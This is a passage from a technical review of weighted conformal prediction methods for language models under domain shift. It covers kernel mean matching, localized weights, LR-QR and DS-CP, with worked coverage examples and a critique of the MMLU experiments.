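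Their theorem bounds the gap between coverage and 1 − α by the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the remaining discrepancy, the second reflects how poorly the kernel can describe the way scores depend on the input, and the third shrinks as the effective sample size grows. The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to certify a threshold, because at 95% confidence the third term alone is about 20 percentage points for an effective sample size of 1,000.

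The selective version, which addresses poor overlap, also assigns each target point a number between 0 and 1. The optimization chooses these numbers together with the source weights, keeping the numbers' average at or above a set minimum. The method then drops the target points with low numbers and repeats the matching on the rest.

The experiments used five sets of molecules and a neural network that predicted properties such as toxicity. The test set consisted of the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each data set, and the weights came from a 64-number representation inside the network. Laghuvarapu and colleagues measured how far coverage was from its target, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%. These are the means over the five data sets:

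| Method | Average distance from target coverage |
|---|---|
| No weighting | 24.4 points |
| Separate density estimates, 64 dimensions | 24.2 points |
| Logistic classifier | 17.8 points |
| Separate density estimates, 8 dimensions | 14.0 points |
| Kernel mean matching | 11.3 points |
| Selective kernel mean matching | 6.3 points |

Estimating the source and target densities separately and dividing one by the other was almost useless in 64 dimensions but worked much better after a projection to 8. The classifier helped on most data sets but worsened coverage on the HIV activity data set, where the deviation rose from 18.5 to 29.7 points.

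The paper's headline result, a 55% reduction in coverage error, compares the selective version, which kept only half of the test molecules, with the 8-dimensional density estimates. On all the molecules, kernel mean matching reduced the error by about a fifth, which is the fairer figure for a service that has to answer every prompt. Even the selective version's coverage was 21 points off on the hardest data set. These difficulties are unlikely to be smaller for prompts, because a typical sentence embedding has far more dimensions than the representation used for the molecules.

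### Weighting by question clusters

The estimation problem is much easier if the target is a new mixture of known domains. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2025) studies a language model trained on one domain after another, then tested on questions from all of these domains, in unknown proportions and without domain labels.

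The method averages the embeddings of sample questions from each domain to get a centre, then assigns each new question to the nearest centre. Some assignments will be wrong, but the calibration questions' domains are known, so the user can measure how often each kind of mistake occurs and correct the domain totals for the new questions.

Suppose that 90% of history questions and 20% of science questions land in the history cluster, and the rest land in the science cluster. If 480 of 1,000 test questions land in the history cluster, the true number h of history questions satisfies 0.9h + 0.2(1,000 − h) = 480, so h = 400. With more domains, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. Each calibration question then gets a weight proportional to the estimated number of test questions from its domain. This weighting works for Zhou and Cheng because they calibrate on 1,000 questions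 from each domain. With unequal numbers, the user would also have to divide each weight by the domain's share of the calibration set.

Zhou and Cheng sorted TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, into five subjects by keyword. They then built one test set dominated by entertainment, which was hard for the model, and another dominated by geography, which was easy. Unweighted thresholds covered too few correct answers on the entertainment-heavy set and too many on the geography-heavy one. Reweighting brought coverage close to the target on both, as did resampling the calibration questions in the estimated proportions. The estimated number of questions was off by 1% or 2% for the dominant subject and by up to 11% for the smaller ones.

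The method assumes that questions within a domain are exchangeable. The experiment satisfied this by design because it changed only the shares of the subjects. All questions in a domain get the same weight. This keeps the weights stable, but they don't change if history questions shift from easy to hard. A new subject would join the nearest existing cluster.

### Weighting by closeness to one prompt

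Guan developed the main framework for local weights, localized conformal prediction. In Guan (2021), *Localized Conformal Prediction*, a function H(x, x_i) between 0 and 1 measures the closeness of calibration question i to the new prompt x, and the question gets the mass

H(x, x_i) / (H(x, x_1) + … + H(x, x_n) + H(x, x)).

The new prompt's own weight, H(x, x), belongs to the unknown score. A common choice, which *DANCE* (2026) credits to Ghosh and colleagues, is the exponential kernel

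H(x, x_i) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖ / L),

where φ(x) is the representation of the prompt and L is the bandwidth. With L = 0.5, a question at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.37 and one at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.14. A very large L makes all the weights nearly equal and returns the method to ordinary conformal prediction. A very small L leaves the new prompt with hardly any neighbours and most of the mass at infinity.

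These weights do not guarantee coverage even without a domain shift. *Conformal prediction with localization* (Guan, 2019) explains that centring the weights on the new prompt treats it differently from the calibration examples and so breaks exchangeability. To treat all n + 1 examples the same way, the procedure centres the weights on each one in turn and checks whether that example's score falls below its own local threshold. It then adjusts the level of the weighted quantile until at least a share 1 − α of the examples pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this a recalibration step. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) describes a randomized version that also has valid coverage in finite samples.

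Both corrections require the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. They guarantee average coverage in the source domain, so that guarantee may not hold in a new domain.

The shape of the kernel matters as much as the representation. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026), in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, tested local weights on nine image datasets without a domain shift. They first used cosine similarity, the standard measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, directly as the weight. This did not reliably shrink the prediction sets and sometimes enlarged them. A steep S-shaped transformation of the similarity, tuned on the calibration images, shrank the sets in most comparisons, though often only slightly. On aircraft images with APS scores, for example, the average set fell from 18.11 classes to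 17.43.

A likely reason is that raw cosine similarities vary too little. Two images with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the test image would get weights in a ratio of 4 to 3, which is close to weighting them equally. With one of the steeper curves that Fuchs and colleagues considered, the ratio is almost 400 to 1. Coverage of individual classes hardly changed, so the smaller sets did not make the method fairer to difficult classes.

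### Nearest neighbours in language generation

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (Ulmer, Zerva and Martins, 2024) is an early application of local weights to text generation. The model samples each next token from a prediction set of candidates. Because successive tokens depend on one another, Ulmer and colleagues used the approach of Barber and colleagues, which does not require exchangeability.

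They first ran the model over calibration texts and stored its hidden state at every position, together with the APS score of the correct next token. During generation, the current hidden state z retrieves the 100 nearest stored states, and the neighbour with state z_k gets the weight

w_k = exp(−‖z − z_k‖² / τ).

The temperature τ acts as a bandwidth and was tuned on the calibration data. The neighbours' weighted scores determine a new threshold for each token.

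With a 90% target, coverage was 83% to 89% in translation from German and Japanese into English, and the sets contained 17% to 30% of the vocabulary on average. For models calibrated on Wikipedia and tested on other web text, coverage was 94% to 95% with 17% to 20% of the vocabulary. An earlier conformal method, which grouped tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction, covered over 99%, but its sets contained about 90% of the vocabulary or more. Nucleus sampling, a standard method without a coverage guarantee, did better on average on the web text, reaching 89% coverage with 5% of the vocabulary. But its coverage was very uneven, falling to 71% for one model and 0% for the other in the worst group of similarly sized sets.

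Ulmer and colleagues simulated a shift by adding random noise to the models' internal representations. The nearest-neighbour sets kept coverage close to the target, and on the web text they grew considerably to do so. But in translation, the sets tended to be smaller when the model's own probabilities were more spread out. Ulmer and colleagues see this as a strength because the neighbours add evidence beyond those probabilities, but it also means that a small set doesn't indicate a confident model.

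The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and added noise is a poor substitute for a change of subject. The weights also depend on the data, which Barber and colleagues' original proof does not allow. The experiments show that hidden states can be used to find useful neighbours, but coverage in translation still fell short of its target.

### How errors in the weights reduce coverage

For domain-level weights, there are explicit bounds on the damage from a poor estimate. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, considered an estimated ratio ŵ fitted on separate data. If covariate shift holds and the weights average 1 over the source,

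coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E_src |ŵ(x) − w(x)|,

where E_src is the average over the source and w is the true ratio. They also proved an upper bound for the case of no tied scores and a bounded ratio. Weighted coverage then exceeds 1 − α by at most the same estimation error plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

In the anatomy and ethics example, the true ratios are 0.5 and 2. Suppose the classifier's estimates are too close to 1, at 0.8 and 1.4. Ethics questions then make up 47% of the weighted calibration data instead of 67%. The estimation error is the difference between these shares, 20 percentage points, so a threshold meant for 80% coverage guarantees only 60%.

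This is a worst case, in which the misjudged questions are as different in reliability as they could possibly be. Lou and Luo prove a sharper bound that takes the actual difference into account. With high probability over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate in the target is at most

α + Δ_w Δ_s + Δ_shift + η.

Here Δ_w is the average absolute error of the weights, without the factor of ½. Δ_s is half the largest difference in coverage between any two inputs at the same threshold, and η accounts for sampling error. In the example, Δ_w is 0.4. If coverage differs by at most 30 points between the two subjects and does not vary within a subject, Δ_s is 0.15 and the product is 0.06. Poor weights then lower coverage by at most six points instead of 20. If every question had the same distribution of scores, even badly wrong weights would affect coverage only through extra sampling error.

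The remaining term, Δ_shift, measures how much the distribution of scores for a given input changes between the domains. When the input is an embedding, Δ_shift includes the effect of the hidden types described in the previous section. A better classifier can reduce Δ_w but has no effect on Δ_shift.

Even when a guarantee holds on average, the error rate for a particular calibration set can also exceed the limit. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, a standard weighted rule missed 9.9% of answers on average, just within the 10% allowed, but it exceeded 10% in 45% of trials. Lou and Luo's safety margin reduced the share of trials above 10% to 6.5%, with slightly larger sets (3.40 classes instead of 3.25).

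### A threshold without an estimated ratio

Full density ratios are hard to estimate in high dimensions, so Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) try to avoid estimating them in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*. Their method, LR-QR, learns a threshold h(x) that can vary by prompt, such as a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. It needs labelled source data and unlabelled data from both domains.

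The starting point is the pinball loss, the standard loss for learning quantiles. At α = 0.1, a threshold that is too low by a certain amount costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best constant threshold is the 90% quantile of the scores. LR-QR adds a penalty and minimizes

E_src[pinball loss of h] + γ (β² E_src[h(x)²] − 2β E_tgt[h(x)]),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and the method learns the scaling factor β along with h. Up to a constant, the expression in brackets is the average squared difference between βh(x) and the density ratio w(x) over the source. The ratio itself drops out because averaging w(x)h(x) over the source gives the same result as averaging h(x) over the target, and the user can compute the second average directly from unlabelled prompts.

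The penalty thus steers the threshold function towards the ratio, which helps because of a property of the pinball loss. When this loss is minimized, the threshold's errors cancel out under any reweighting that the chosen family of functions can express. If the family includes the true density ratio, they cancel under the target distribution, so target coverage is correct. With the penalty and unlimited data, coverage is then at least 1 − α. If the family does not include the ratio, coverage can fall short by up to the root-mean-square distance between the ratio and the nearest function in the family. Limited data add further error. For text, the embedding must therefore still be rich enough for a simple function of it to approximate the ratio, and covariate shift must still hold in that embedding.

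Joshi and colleagues tested LR-QR on RxRx1, a set of microscope images used to test whether a model can identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell received. Lighting and other conditions differ between laboratory experiments, and they used each of 14 experiments in turn as the target domain. Without weighting, coverage missed the intended 90% by an average of 5.36 percentage points. Weights from a logistic classifier on the model's internal features reduced this only to 4.03 points, while LR-QR reduced it to 1.56. LR-QR's prediction sets were about as large as those of the other methods, so larger sets do not explain the improvement.

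## Setting the threshold with domain-shift-aware conformal prediction

Lin and colleagues use domain-shift-aware conformal prediction (DS-CP) to turn classifier weights into a threshold for a language model. They released the method in October 2025 and revised it in May 2026 for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It mostly applies weighted conformal prediction to prompt embeddings. The main change is to the mass at infinity, the share of the total weight that stands for the new prompt's unknown score. Weighted conformal prediction computes this share from each new prompt's own density ratio, whereas DS-CP uses a single number, λ, for all prompts. This keeps the answer sets usable when the estimated weights are extreme, but it loses the exact coverage guarantee.

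### The procedure

The user needs n labelled source questions, a batch of unlabelled target prompts, an embedding model and an error rate α. The steps are:

1. Run the language model on each calibration question and compute the score s_i of the correct answer.
2. Embed the calibration questions and the target prompts.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and convert its probabilities into an estimated density ratio ŵ_i for each calibration question.
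4. Set λ to the largest of these n weights.
5. Give calibration question i the mass m_i = ŵ_i / (ŵ_1 + … + ŵ_n + λ), and put the remaining mass, m_∞ = λ / (ŵ_1 + … + ŵ_n + λ), at infinity.
6. Sort the scores and add up their masses from the lowest. The threshold is the first score at which the total reaches 1 − α. If the total never gets there, the threshold is infinite.
7. For each target prompt, return every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

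Steps 1 to 6 do not depend on which target prompt the user wants to answer, so the whole batch shares one threshold. The answer sets still differ because the model's probabilities differ between prompts. The paper's abstract misleadingly describes the weights as based on proximity to the test prompt. The lay summary more accurately describes them as based on similarity to the new setting.

The user can apply a shared threshold to later prompts without embedding them, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. If the mix changes, the user has to repeat steps 2 to 6 with a new batch, but can keep the old calibration scores.

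The role of λ is easier to see if the mass at infinity is left out of the sum. The DS-CP threshold is the weighted quantile of the calibration scores alone, taken at the level

(1 − α) × (1 + λ / (ŵ_1 + … + ŵ_n))

instead of 1 − α. A larger λ therefore works as a safety margin, which raises the threshold and lengthens the answer sets. If the level exceeds 1, the threshold is infinite.

### An example with general and medical questions

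Suppose the calibration set contains 60 general and 30 medical questions, while 20% of the target prompts are general and 80% are medical. The density ratio is 0.2 ÷ (2/3) = 0.3 for general questions and 0.8 ÷ (1/3) = 2.4 for medical ones. Assume the classifier recovers these ratios exactly, and the calibration scores reflect the model's reliability on each subject in both domains.

The calibration weights add up to 60 × 0.3 + 30 × 2.4 = 90. The largest weight is 2.4, so λ = 2.4 and the total is 92.4. The scores and their accumulated masses are:

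| Score | General questions | Medical questions | Accumulated mass, equal weights | Accumulated mass, DS-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 9 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Infinity | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At α = 0.2, the ordinary threshold is 0.50, which covers 95% of general questions but only 60% of medical ones. Overall coverage is 83% in the source, where most questions are general. In the target, where 80% of questions are medical, it is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67, well below the intended 80%.

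With the DS-CP weights, the scores of 0.50 hold only 65% of the mass, so the threshold rises to 0.80. This threshold covers all general questions and 90% of medical ones, so coverage in the target is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.92. That is 12 points above the 80% the user asked for, because there are no scores between 0.50 and 0.80 at which to set the threshold.

The new threshold makes the prediction sets larger because, with the LAC score, an option needs a probability of only 0.2 to enter one, instead of 0.5. The new threshold applies to general prompts too, although the old one already covered 95% of them.

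Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, study this kind of shift, in which the shares of known groups change but the distribution within each group does not. One example is a study that recruits too many students from some schools and too few from others, but picks students at random within each school. Their method weights each group by its target share divided by its share of the calibration set. It also produces one threshold for all prompts, which is again 0.80 in the example above, but it puts no mass at infinity. Their guarantee falls slightly short of 1 − α, and they note that adding the mass at infinity would not fix this. Each group's share of the source is only estimated from the calibration set, so the weights are not exact even in this simple case.

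### Why λ replaces the new prompt's weight

One reason to take λ from the calibration weights is that they are usually much smaller than the weight estimated for a new prompt that the classifier confidently assigns to the target. As the previous section showed, such a prompt can put nearly all the mass at infinity, which would make its answer set useless.

The other reason comes from the coverage proof, which extends Barber and colleagues' argument for fixed weights. The proof considers what happens to the threshold if calibration question i and the new prompt trade scores. Before the trade, the score s_i has mass m_i, and infinity has mass m_∞. After the trade, s_i has mass m_∞, and the new prompt's score has mass m_i. If m_∞ is at least as large as m_i, the trade cannot reduce the accumulated mass at any finite value, so it cannot raise the threshold. A new score above the actual threshold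 is therefore also above the threshold after any such trade. The proof relies on this step, which can fail if λ is smaller than one of the calibration weights.

The proof therefore requires λ to be at least as large as every ŵ_i. The smallest such λ is the largest calibration weight, and any higher value would only enlarge the answer sets. Dividing all the weights by this λ gives calibration weights between 0 and 1 and a weight of 1 for the new prompt, which is the form Barber and colleagues use.

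The October 2025 version of the paper described 1 as a natural baseline for λ. True density ratios average 1 over the source, and if the weights do too, λ = 1 meets the condition only when all the weights are equal. The revised version sets λ to the largest weight by default, which gave the best balance between coverage and set size in Lin and colleagues' tests on MMLU.

### Coverage can fail even when the ratios are known

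The exact theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues requires the weight placed at infinity to be the new prompt's own density ratio. If λ is at least as large as that ratio for every target prompt, DS-CP's answer sets contain those of the exact method, so the guarantee still holds. This is the case for the general and medical questions, where no prompt has a ratio above 2.4. But the largest weight in the calibration set can be smaller than the largest in the target, because the prompts with the highest ratios are by definition rare in the source and the calibration set may not include any.

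Suppose questions about drug interactions make up 1% of the source and half of the target. Their density ratio is 50, and the ratio for all other questions is about 0.5. The correct answer always scores 0.95 on drug interactions and 0.10 on everything else. The user knows the ratios exactly, has ten calibration questions and sets α = 0.2.

With 90% probability, none of the ten questions is about drug interactions. The calibration weights are then equal, the mass at infinity is 1/11, and the threshold is 0.10. The answer sets miss the correct answer to every drug-interaction prompt, so coverage in the target is 50%. In the other 10% of cases, the sets always contain the correct answer, usually because they contain every option. Average coverage is about 55%, far below the promised 80%.

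The exact method avoids this failure. For a drug-interaction prompt, it puts a weight of 50 at infinity, while the ten calibration questions have a total weight of about 5, so it returns every answer. Bhattacharyya and Barber's method also avoids it because it puts a missing group's entire target share at infinity. Here that share is 50%, so the threshold is infinite. DS-CP has no such safeguard because it takes λ only from the calibration questions.

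The problem shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 100 questions, the chance of missing the rare type falls to 37% and average coverage rises to about 82%. The overlap condition holds in both cases because drug-interaction questions occur in the source, so a user cannot rule out this failure just by showing that the source contains every kind of target prompt.

### Mass at infinity and effective sample size

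A threshold without any mass at infinity would be slightly too low on average. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) illustrates this with ten calibration scores, equal weights and a 90% target. The 90% quantile of the ten scores is the ninth smallest, which gives average coverage of 9/11, or 82%. Including the eleventh point at infinity raises the threshold to the tenth smallest score, which gives average coverage of 10/11, or 91%.

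Too much mass at infinity makes the answer sets useless. Suppose the calibration set in the main example had only 6 general and 3 medical questions. The density ratios would still be 0.3 and 2.4, but the calibration weights would add up to only 9. The mass at infinity would be 2.4/11.4 = 0.21, which exceeds α = 0.2, so DS-CP would return every possible answer for every prompt. The exact method would do this only for medical prompts. For a general prompt, it would put a mass of only 0.3/9.3 = 0.03 at infinity and could still give a shorter list. With 8 general and 4 medical questions, the mass at infinity would fall to 2.4/14.4 = 0.17, so the DS-CP threshold would be finite.

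Lin and colleagues' Proposition 4.5 relates this mass to the effective sample size, n_eff. With λ equal to the largest weight,

1 / (n_eff + 1) ≤ m_∞ ≤ 1 / (√n_eff + 1).

The full calibration set has an effective sample size of 8,100/178.2, or about 45, so the mass at infinity must be between 0.02 and 0.13. Its actual value is 0.026. For the nine-question set, the effective sample size is 4.5 and the limits are 0.18 and 0.32.

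Since the threshold is infinite when m_∞ exceeds α, the proposition leads to a simple rule. DS-CP returns every answer if n_eff is below 1/α − 1, and has a finite threshold if n_eff is at least (1/α − 1)². The two limits are far apart:

| Error rate α | Every answer if n_eff is below | Finite threshold if n_eff is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 361 |

Between these limits, the result depends on how the weights are spread. Fifty equally weighted questions have an effective sample size of 50 and put 2% of the mass at infinity. If one question has a weight of 10 and 6,000 others have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is still about 49, but the mass at infinity is 12.5%. At α = 0.1, the method therefore returns every answer with the larger calibration set but not with the smaller one.

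The effective sample size only approximates the threshold's precision because it ignores the scores. Pournaderi derives the large-sample variance of the weighted share of scores below a given value, which depends on whether the heavily weighted questions tend to have high or low scores. For the general and medical questions, this formula gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the share of scores at or below 0.50. A sample of 42 equally weighted questions would be equally precise, compared with the effective sample size of 45. Roughly one calibration set in fifty would leave the threshold at 0.50, and coverage would then be 67% even with the correct weights.

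Pournaderi proves that this variability shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate if and only if the average squared density ratio over the source is finite. The largest possible ratio does not affect this rate. But DS-CP sets λ from the largest ratio in the calibration set, so a single unusual calibration question can change the threshold for every test question.

An example from Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, makes the effect easy to calculate. A small group makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, so its density ratio is 21, compared with 0.99 for everything else. With 1,000 calibration questions, there is a 39% chance that at least one belongs to the small group. The mass at infinity is 0.1% if none does and 2% if exactly one does. At α = 0.05, that one question raises the level of the weighted quantile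 from 95.1% to 97.0%, which can lengthen the answer sets for all prompts, even though only about 1% of prompts come from the small group.

This effect fades as the calibration set grows. When the average squared ratio is finite, the largest of n weights grows more slowly than √n, while their sum grows in proportion to n. λ therefore becomes a negligible share of the total and has a negligible influence on the threshold.

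### The coverage theorems

The paper has three lower bounds on coverage and one upper bound. Theorem 4.1 is the most general. It requires λ to be at least as large as every calibration weight, but the weights do not have to be accurate, and covariate shift does not have to hold. It states that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i E[m_i D_i],

where D_i measures how much a trade between calibration question i and the new prompt changes the joint distribution of the scores. More precisely, D_i is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the trade, given the weights.

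The proof uses an example drawn at random from the n + 1, each with probability equal to its mass. In any list of scores, those strictly above the weighted (1 − α) quantile have a combined mass of at most α. So if the trades never changed the distribution of the scores, the chance of missing the correct answer would be at most α. A trade that changes the distribution can add at most m_i D_i to that chance.

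The theorem's distances must be measured given the weights. The October 2025 version measured them without fixing the weights, which implied that the loss disappears whenever the source and target are the same. That is false for some weights. Suppose half the questions in both domains are easy, with a score of 0.1, and half are hard, with a score of 0.9. If every easy question has a weight of 1 and every hard one a weight of 0, the threshold is 0.1 and coverage is 50%, whatever coverage the user asked for. The original version gives a loss of zero because the scores are exchangeable. In the revised version, a calibration question with a weight of 1 is known to be easy, while the new prompt may be easy or hard. The distance D_i is therefore 0.5, and the theorem correctly allows for a large loss.

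Theorem 4.2 replaces the joint distributions with something easier to interpret. Let P_i be the distribution of the correct answer's score given the embedding of calibration question i, and P_new the same for the new prompt. If the scores are independent once the embeddings are known, and each depends only on its own embedding, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ_i E[m_i TV(P_i, P_new)],

where TV is the total variation distance. The loss is small if most of the mass lies on calibration questions that the model answers about as reliably as the new prompt.

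A serious weakness of this bound is that it compares calibration questions with individual prompts and not with the target as a whole. It therefore allows for a loss of coverage even when there is no shift, if reliability varies across embeddings. Suppose the target has the same mix as the source in the main example, two-thirds general and one-third medical, and all weights equal 1. Ordinary conformal prediction then guarantees 80% coverage. But the score distributions of the two subjects are 0.35 apart, and a calibration question and a new prompt come from different subjects 44% of the time. The loss in Theorem 4.2 is about 2 × 0.44 × 0.35 = 0.31, so the theorem guarantees only 49%.

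The next table compares the two bounds with the actual coverage in the main example, treating the subject as the embedding:

| Case | Guarantee from Theorem 4.1 | Guarantee from Theorem 4.2 | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, equal weights | 80% | 49% | 83% |
| Shift, equal weights | 64% | 38% | 67% |
| Shift, DS-CP weights | 69% | 58% | 92% |

Both bounds improve with reweighting, so they reflect some of its benefit. But neither reaches 80% in the last row, even though the ratios are correct and the exact theorem would guarantee 80%. If the target had only one kind of prompt, such as medical, the general questions would have a weight of zero, every remaining calibration question would match the new prompt, and both theorems would guarantee the full 80%.

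Theorem 4.3 expresses the loss in terms of distances between embeddings. It assumes that each embedding has a single score distribution, which is the same in both domains, and that this distribution changes gradually: for two embeddings at a distance d, the score distributions differ by at most L × d in total variation. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2L Σ_i E[m_i d(z_i, z_new)],

where z_i and z_new are the embeddings of calibration question i and the new prompt. This seems to justify the use of text similarity, because calibration questions that lie close to the new prompt contribute little to the loss.

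In practice the distances are rarely small. For embeddings scaled to length one, a cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1. If that is the average distance, keeping the loss below five percentage points requires L to be at most 0.025. Two prompts at a distance of 1 would then have nearly identical score distributions, so the calibration data would hardly need reweighting. Weights that favour the calibration questions nearest to each prompt would make the bound smaller, but DS-CP uses the same weights for the whole batch.

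The assumption that both domains share one score distribution per embedding is even more important. It is the validity condition for embedding weights, and it rules out a hidden shift. In the earlier case where easy and hard questions share an embedding, all the distances are zero, so the formula in Theorem 4.3 gives no coverage loss, even though actual coverage falls from 90% to 70%. This does not contradict the theorem, because its assumption fails here, but a user who looked only at the embeddings would have no warning. Theorem 4.2 does not need this assumption because its loss term includes the difference between the domains.

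Theorem 4.4 limits how far coverage can exceed its target. If no two scores tie,

coverage < 1 − α + E[m_∞] + Σ_i E[m_i D_i].

Coverage can therefore be well above 1 − α when the mass at infinity or the mismatch between the domains is large. Tied scores can raise it further. The main example has many ties, so its 92% coverage does not contradict the theorem.

We cannot tell from a mismatch whether coverage will be too high or too low. In an example from Barber and colleagues, the prediction sets cover too little if outcomes become more variable over time and too much if they become less variable, but the bounds are the same in both cases.

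Together, the theorems guarantee coverage close to 1 − α when the weighted calibration scores closely resemble the target scores. They do not guarantee that the weights produce this resemblance, and a user without target labels cannot compute any of the lower bounds. Like the ordinary guarantee, they apply only to average coverage.

### A stronger guarantee when the ratios are known and bounded

Pournaderi offers a guarantee for the calibration set that the user actually has, on the condition that the density ratios are known and never exceed some number B. With n calibration questions, the chance that the error rate in the target exceeds α + γ is at most

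exp(−2nγ² / B²).

Pournaderi proves this for the weighted quantile with no mass at infinity. Adding mass there can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee also applies to DS-CP with the true ratios, for any λ. Covariate shift still has to hold for the representation the ratios are based on.

For the general and medical questions, B is 2.4. With 90 calibration questions, the formula gives 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 51%, compared with the user's target of 20%. With 9,000 questions, the limit falls to about 23%. A sharper version of the bound, which uses the average ratio among the target prompts where the ratio is highest, lowers these limits to 42% and 21.6%. A user who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 20% can also set a lower α. With 9,000 questions and the simpler formula, about 0.17 is enough.

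## What the experiments show

Users cannot compute DS-CP's coverage bounds without target labels, so the case for the method depends largely on benchmarks. In these tests, researchers withhold the correct answers to the target questions during calibration, then use them to measure coverage. Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP this way and found that it raises coverage when the subject changes. Their experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from text similarity and how much from a higher threshold alone.

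### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

Lin and colleagues took their questions and model outputs from *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which sampled 10,000 MMLU questions and added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to the four original options, so a prediction set can hold up to six. They divided the questions into 17 broad subjects, averaging about 590 questions each. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs, with a 90% coverage target. Repeating this for 16 open models gave 4,352 coverage measurements. These are far from independent, because each subject appears in 32 of the pairs and every model answered the same questions.

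The main experiment used LAC scores, MiniLM embeddings and an XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees. The target prompts used to train the classifier were the test questions, without their answers. DS-CP is meant to work this way on a batch, but the experiment does not show how well the threshold works on later prompts.

With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had subject pairs on which coverage fell well below 90%, and for several models the median over all pairs was also below 90%. DS-CP raised the median for all 16 models and substantially reduced the shortfalls. Its prediction sets were generally larger, though Lin and colleagues call the increase modest. They present these results as plots and give no figures for average coverage or set size, so it is hard to judge whether the better coverage justifies the larger sets.

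Ordinary conformal prediction should fall below 90% coverage on about half of the subject pairs, because every two subjects appear in both orders. If a threshold calibrated on biology is too low for law, the threshold for the reverse pair is too high. A perfect correction would raise coverage in the first case and lower it in the second, leaving the median near 90%. DS-CP instead raised the median for every model, and in further tests its coverage was mostly centred above 90%. So the method enlarges the prediction sets overall, even if it also fits them to the target subject.

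The models are older ones, including Llama 2, Falcon and early versions of Qwen. Ye and colleagues had tested those with 6 to 14 billion parameters on calibration and test questions from the same population. These models answered between 24% and 64% of the MMLU questions correctly and needed 2.7 to 3.9 options on average to reach about 90% coverage. The weakest did no better than guessing among the four original options. GPT-4 answered 82% correctly and needed 1.65 options. A model that answers more than 90% of the questions correctly in every subject could reach 90% coverage with its top answer alone, so repeating the experiment with such a model would require harder questions.

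The design also makes reweighting difficult, because the source contains only one subject and the target contains a different one. If the source is law and the target is chemistry, the classifier can only pick out the law questions that look slightly more like chemistry than the others do. The model may be more or less reliable on these questions than on chemistry questions. Reweighting was easier in the previous section's general and medical example, because both subjects occurred in the source and only their shares changed.

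Lin and colleagues reused stored model outputs from one prompt format, so calibration and testing always shared a set-up. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions the same but varied settings such as the temperature and the quantization mode, which determines how coarsely the model's numbers are rounded to save memory. Across 8 models, 4 benchmarks and 12 configurations, they found that tests using the same settings as calibration can substantially overstate coverage in use, by amounts that differ between models and data sets. Weights based on prompt text cannot correct this loss of coverage, because every density ratio is 1 when the prompts are the same in both domains.

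### Changing λ, the embeddings and the classifier

Lin and colleagues varied the mass at infinity by setting λ to γ times the largest calibration weight, with γ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. As expected, coverage never fell as γ increased. When γ was below 1, coverage could be too low on pairs with a large shift. Raising γ above 1 hardly improved coverage but made the sets grow quickly, which supports the default of γ = 1.

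The sets grow quickly because a larger γ raises the threshold. Suppose the calibration weights add up to 20 times the largest weight. The threshold is then the 94.5% quantile of the weighted calibration scores at γ = 1, instead of the 90% quantile, and the 99% quantile at γ = 2. At γ = 5, the mass at infinity is 20%, which exceeds the 10% error rate, so every set contains all six options.

Coverage and set size had similar distributions whether the embedding model was MiniLM, MPNet or E5, and whether the classifier was XGBoost, a small neural network or logistic regression. APS scores led to the same conclusions as LAC scores. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that DS-CP is robust to standard choices, which is reassuring for users who have no labels to compare the options. But the results could also be similar because most of the gain came from the mass at infinity, which all these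 versions include. In that case, the quality of the embedding would hardly matter.

### Better matching or larger sets

To check whether DS-CP just enlarges every set, Lin and colleagues compared its coverage with that of ordinary conformal prediction for each subject pair. Where ordinary coverage was below 90%, DS-CP raised it for most pairs, with the largest gains where it was lowest. Where ordinary coverage was already sufficient, DS-CP changed it little. They concluded that DS-CP corrects for the shift selectively.

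Enlarging all the sets regardless of the prompts would produce the same pattern, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. A pair that starts at 98% can gain at most two points, while a pair that starts at 70% can gain up to 30.

Suppose the source scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.90. Suppose also that the share of correct answers scoring above a threshold q is √(1 − q) on a hard target subject and (1 − q)² on an easy one. The threshold of 0.90 then covers 68% of the hard questions and 99% of the easy ones. Raising the threshold to 0.95 for both subjects, which requires no information about either, increases coverage to 78% on the hard subject, where the gain is most needed, and to 99.75% on the easy one.

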